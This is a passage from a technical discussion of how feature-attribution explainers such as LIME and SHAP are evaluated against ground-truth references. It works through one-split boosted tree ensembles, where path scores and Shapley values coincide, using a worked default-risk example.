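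Rahnama and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP pass the sanity check for linear regression but fail it for logistic regression, and that nobody should trust them for high-stakes classification as they stand. The table suggests a narrower conclusion, since almost all of the failure occurs on datasets with categorical features, where the reference itself is questionable. But subtracting averages seems unlikely to explain correlations of almost exactly zero, because the numerical features in those datasets should still match. Three quite different explainers did about as well as random numbers, which could also indicate an error in how the study matched the encoded columns.

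The linear regression results are also puzzling. For a linear model, LPI with signed changes gives $w_j(\mu_j - x_j)$, which has the same absolute value as the Shapley value. When the feature averages $\mu_j$ are zero, both have the same absolute value as the reference. Rahnama and colleagues compared absolute values, so LPI and KernelSHAP should both have had correlations of 1 with the reference. LPI's correlation averaged 0.68 and fell to −0.11 on an earthquake dataset. Background data with slightly different averages might explain KernelSHAP's correlation of 0.92, but seems unlikely to explain LPI's result. Even when the reference comes from a transparent model, a low correlation can be due to the experiment rather than the explainer.

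Some evaluators carry the linear reference over to tree ensembles. Islam, Weber and colleagues, in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, trained an XGBoost model on synthetic data about flight delays, with 500 trees up to seven splits deep. Their reference multiplies each feature's value by a weight $\omega_j$ that is the same for every flight, then rescales the products to add up to the prediction $\hat y$:

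$$r_j = \hat y\,\frac{\omega_j x_j}{\sum_k \omega_k x_k}.$$

This reference gives zero to any feature whose value is zero. In a loan model, income would get an attribution of zero for an applicant with no income, even if the lack of income was the main reason for the high predicted risk. The reference also changes when a feature's value changes without crossing a threshold, even though the trees' output stays the same.

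### Ensembles with one split per tree

There is one kind of tree ensemble for which an additive reference is exact. If every tree has a single split, no tree can combine two features, so the model is a sum of one-feature functions:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_j g_j(x_j).$$

Statisticians call this a generalized additive model. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg establish a general correspondence between such models and Shapley values and extend it to explanations with interaction terms.

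For one-split trees, the main references coincide. Let tree $t$ test feature $j_t$ and output $a_t$ on the left and $b_t$ on the right, after any scaling by the learning rate. If a share $p_t$ of the training rows goes left, its average output is

$$\bar f_t = p_t a_t + (1-p_t)\,b_t.$$

The path has only one step, from the root's value $\bar f_t$ to the leaf's output $f_t(x)$, so the path value score of feature $j_t$ is $f_t(x) - \bar f_t$.

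For the path-dependent Shapley value, the expected output is $f_t(x)$ if $j_t$ is known and $\bar f_t$ if it is not. The other features make no difference, so adding $j_t$ changes the expected output by $f_t(x) - \bar f_t$ whatever order the features are added in.

The marginal Shapley value fills in an unknown $j_t$ from the background data. If these are the training rows, a share $p_t$ of them goes left, and the average is again $\bar f_t$. Adding up the trees gives the same result for all three:

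$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{t:\,j_t=j}\bigl[f_t(x) - \bar f_t\bigr] = g_j(x_j) - \bar g_j,$$

where $\bar g_j$ is the average of $g_j$ over the training rows.

For example, suppose a boosted model of default risk adds up three trees:

| Split | Output if true | Output if false | Share of rows where true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income below 40 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.20 |
| Debt above 10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 50% | 0.25 |
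| Income below 20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 20% | 0.02 |

An applicant with an income of 15 and debts of 20 has a predicted risk of 0.80, compared with an average of 0.47. All three methods attribute $0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18$ to income and $0.15$ to debt, which add up to the difference of 0.33.

The agreement requires node values to be averages of the leaf outputs, and the training counts and background data to come from the same rows. Small differences can appear in a random forest because each tree has its own resample. Path frequency does not agree even under ideal conditions, since it gives income 2/3 and debt 1/3 for every applicant. Conditional Shapley values can differ too, because they share credit between correlated features. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) states that even an additive model has no unique additive explanation if its components are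 correlated.

Still, this reference is much fairer to a model-agnostic explainer than the path scores of deeper trees, because the arrangement of the trees cannot affect it. If two one-split ensembles return the same output for every possible input, their functions $g_j$ can differ only by constants, which disappear when the averages are subtracted.

An ensemble of one-split trees can expose reversed signs, mismatched columns or an explanation on the wrong output scale, but it is less useful for comparing working explainers. Its expected output is a sum with one term per known feature, so KernelSHAP's regression is exact with only a few different subsets of features, as long as no setting drops features from the regression. This probably also explains why Rahnama and colleagues found, to their surprise, that KernelSHAP's accuracy on linear regression did not change with the number of samples.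 A perfect score on a one-split ensemble therefore does not show how many samples KernelSHAP needs when features interact.

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictions?* derives references from the additive structure of formulas, neural networks and generalized additive models, and reports that all the explainers it tests, including LIME and SHAP, eventually fail. LIME can miss the reference on a one-split ensemble if no debt threshold lies within its neighbourhood. It then gives debt a coefficient near zero, although the reference score is 0.15. The coefficient correctly describes how the output responds to small changes in debt, but the reference score compares this applicant with the average.

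An ensemble of one-split trees cannot represent the interaction in the fever and cough model, which returns 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. The closest such an ensemble can get is 60 for both symptoms, 20 for only one, and −20 for neither. For a patient with both symptoms, path value and Shapley values are the same in this ensemble, 20 for each symptom. They differ in the original tree because they divide the interaction differently.
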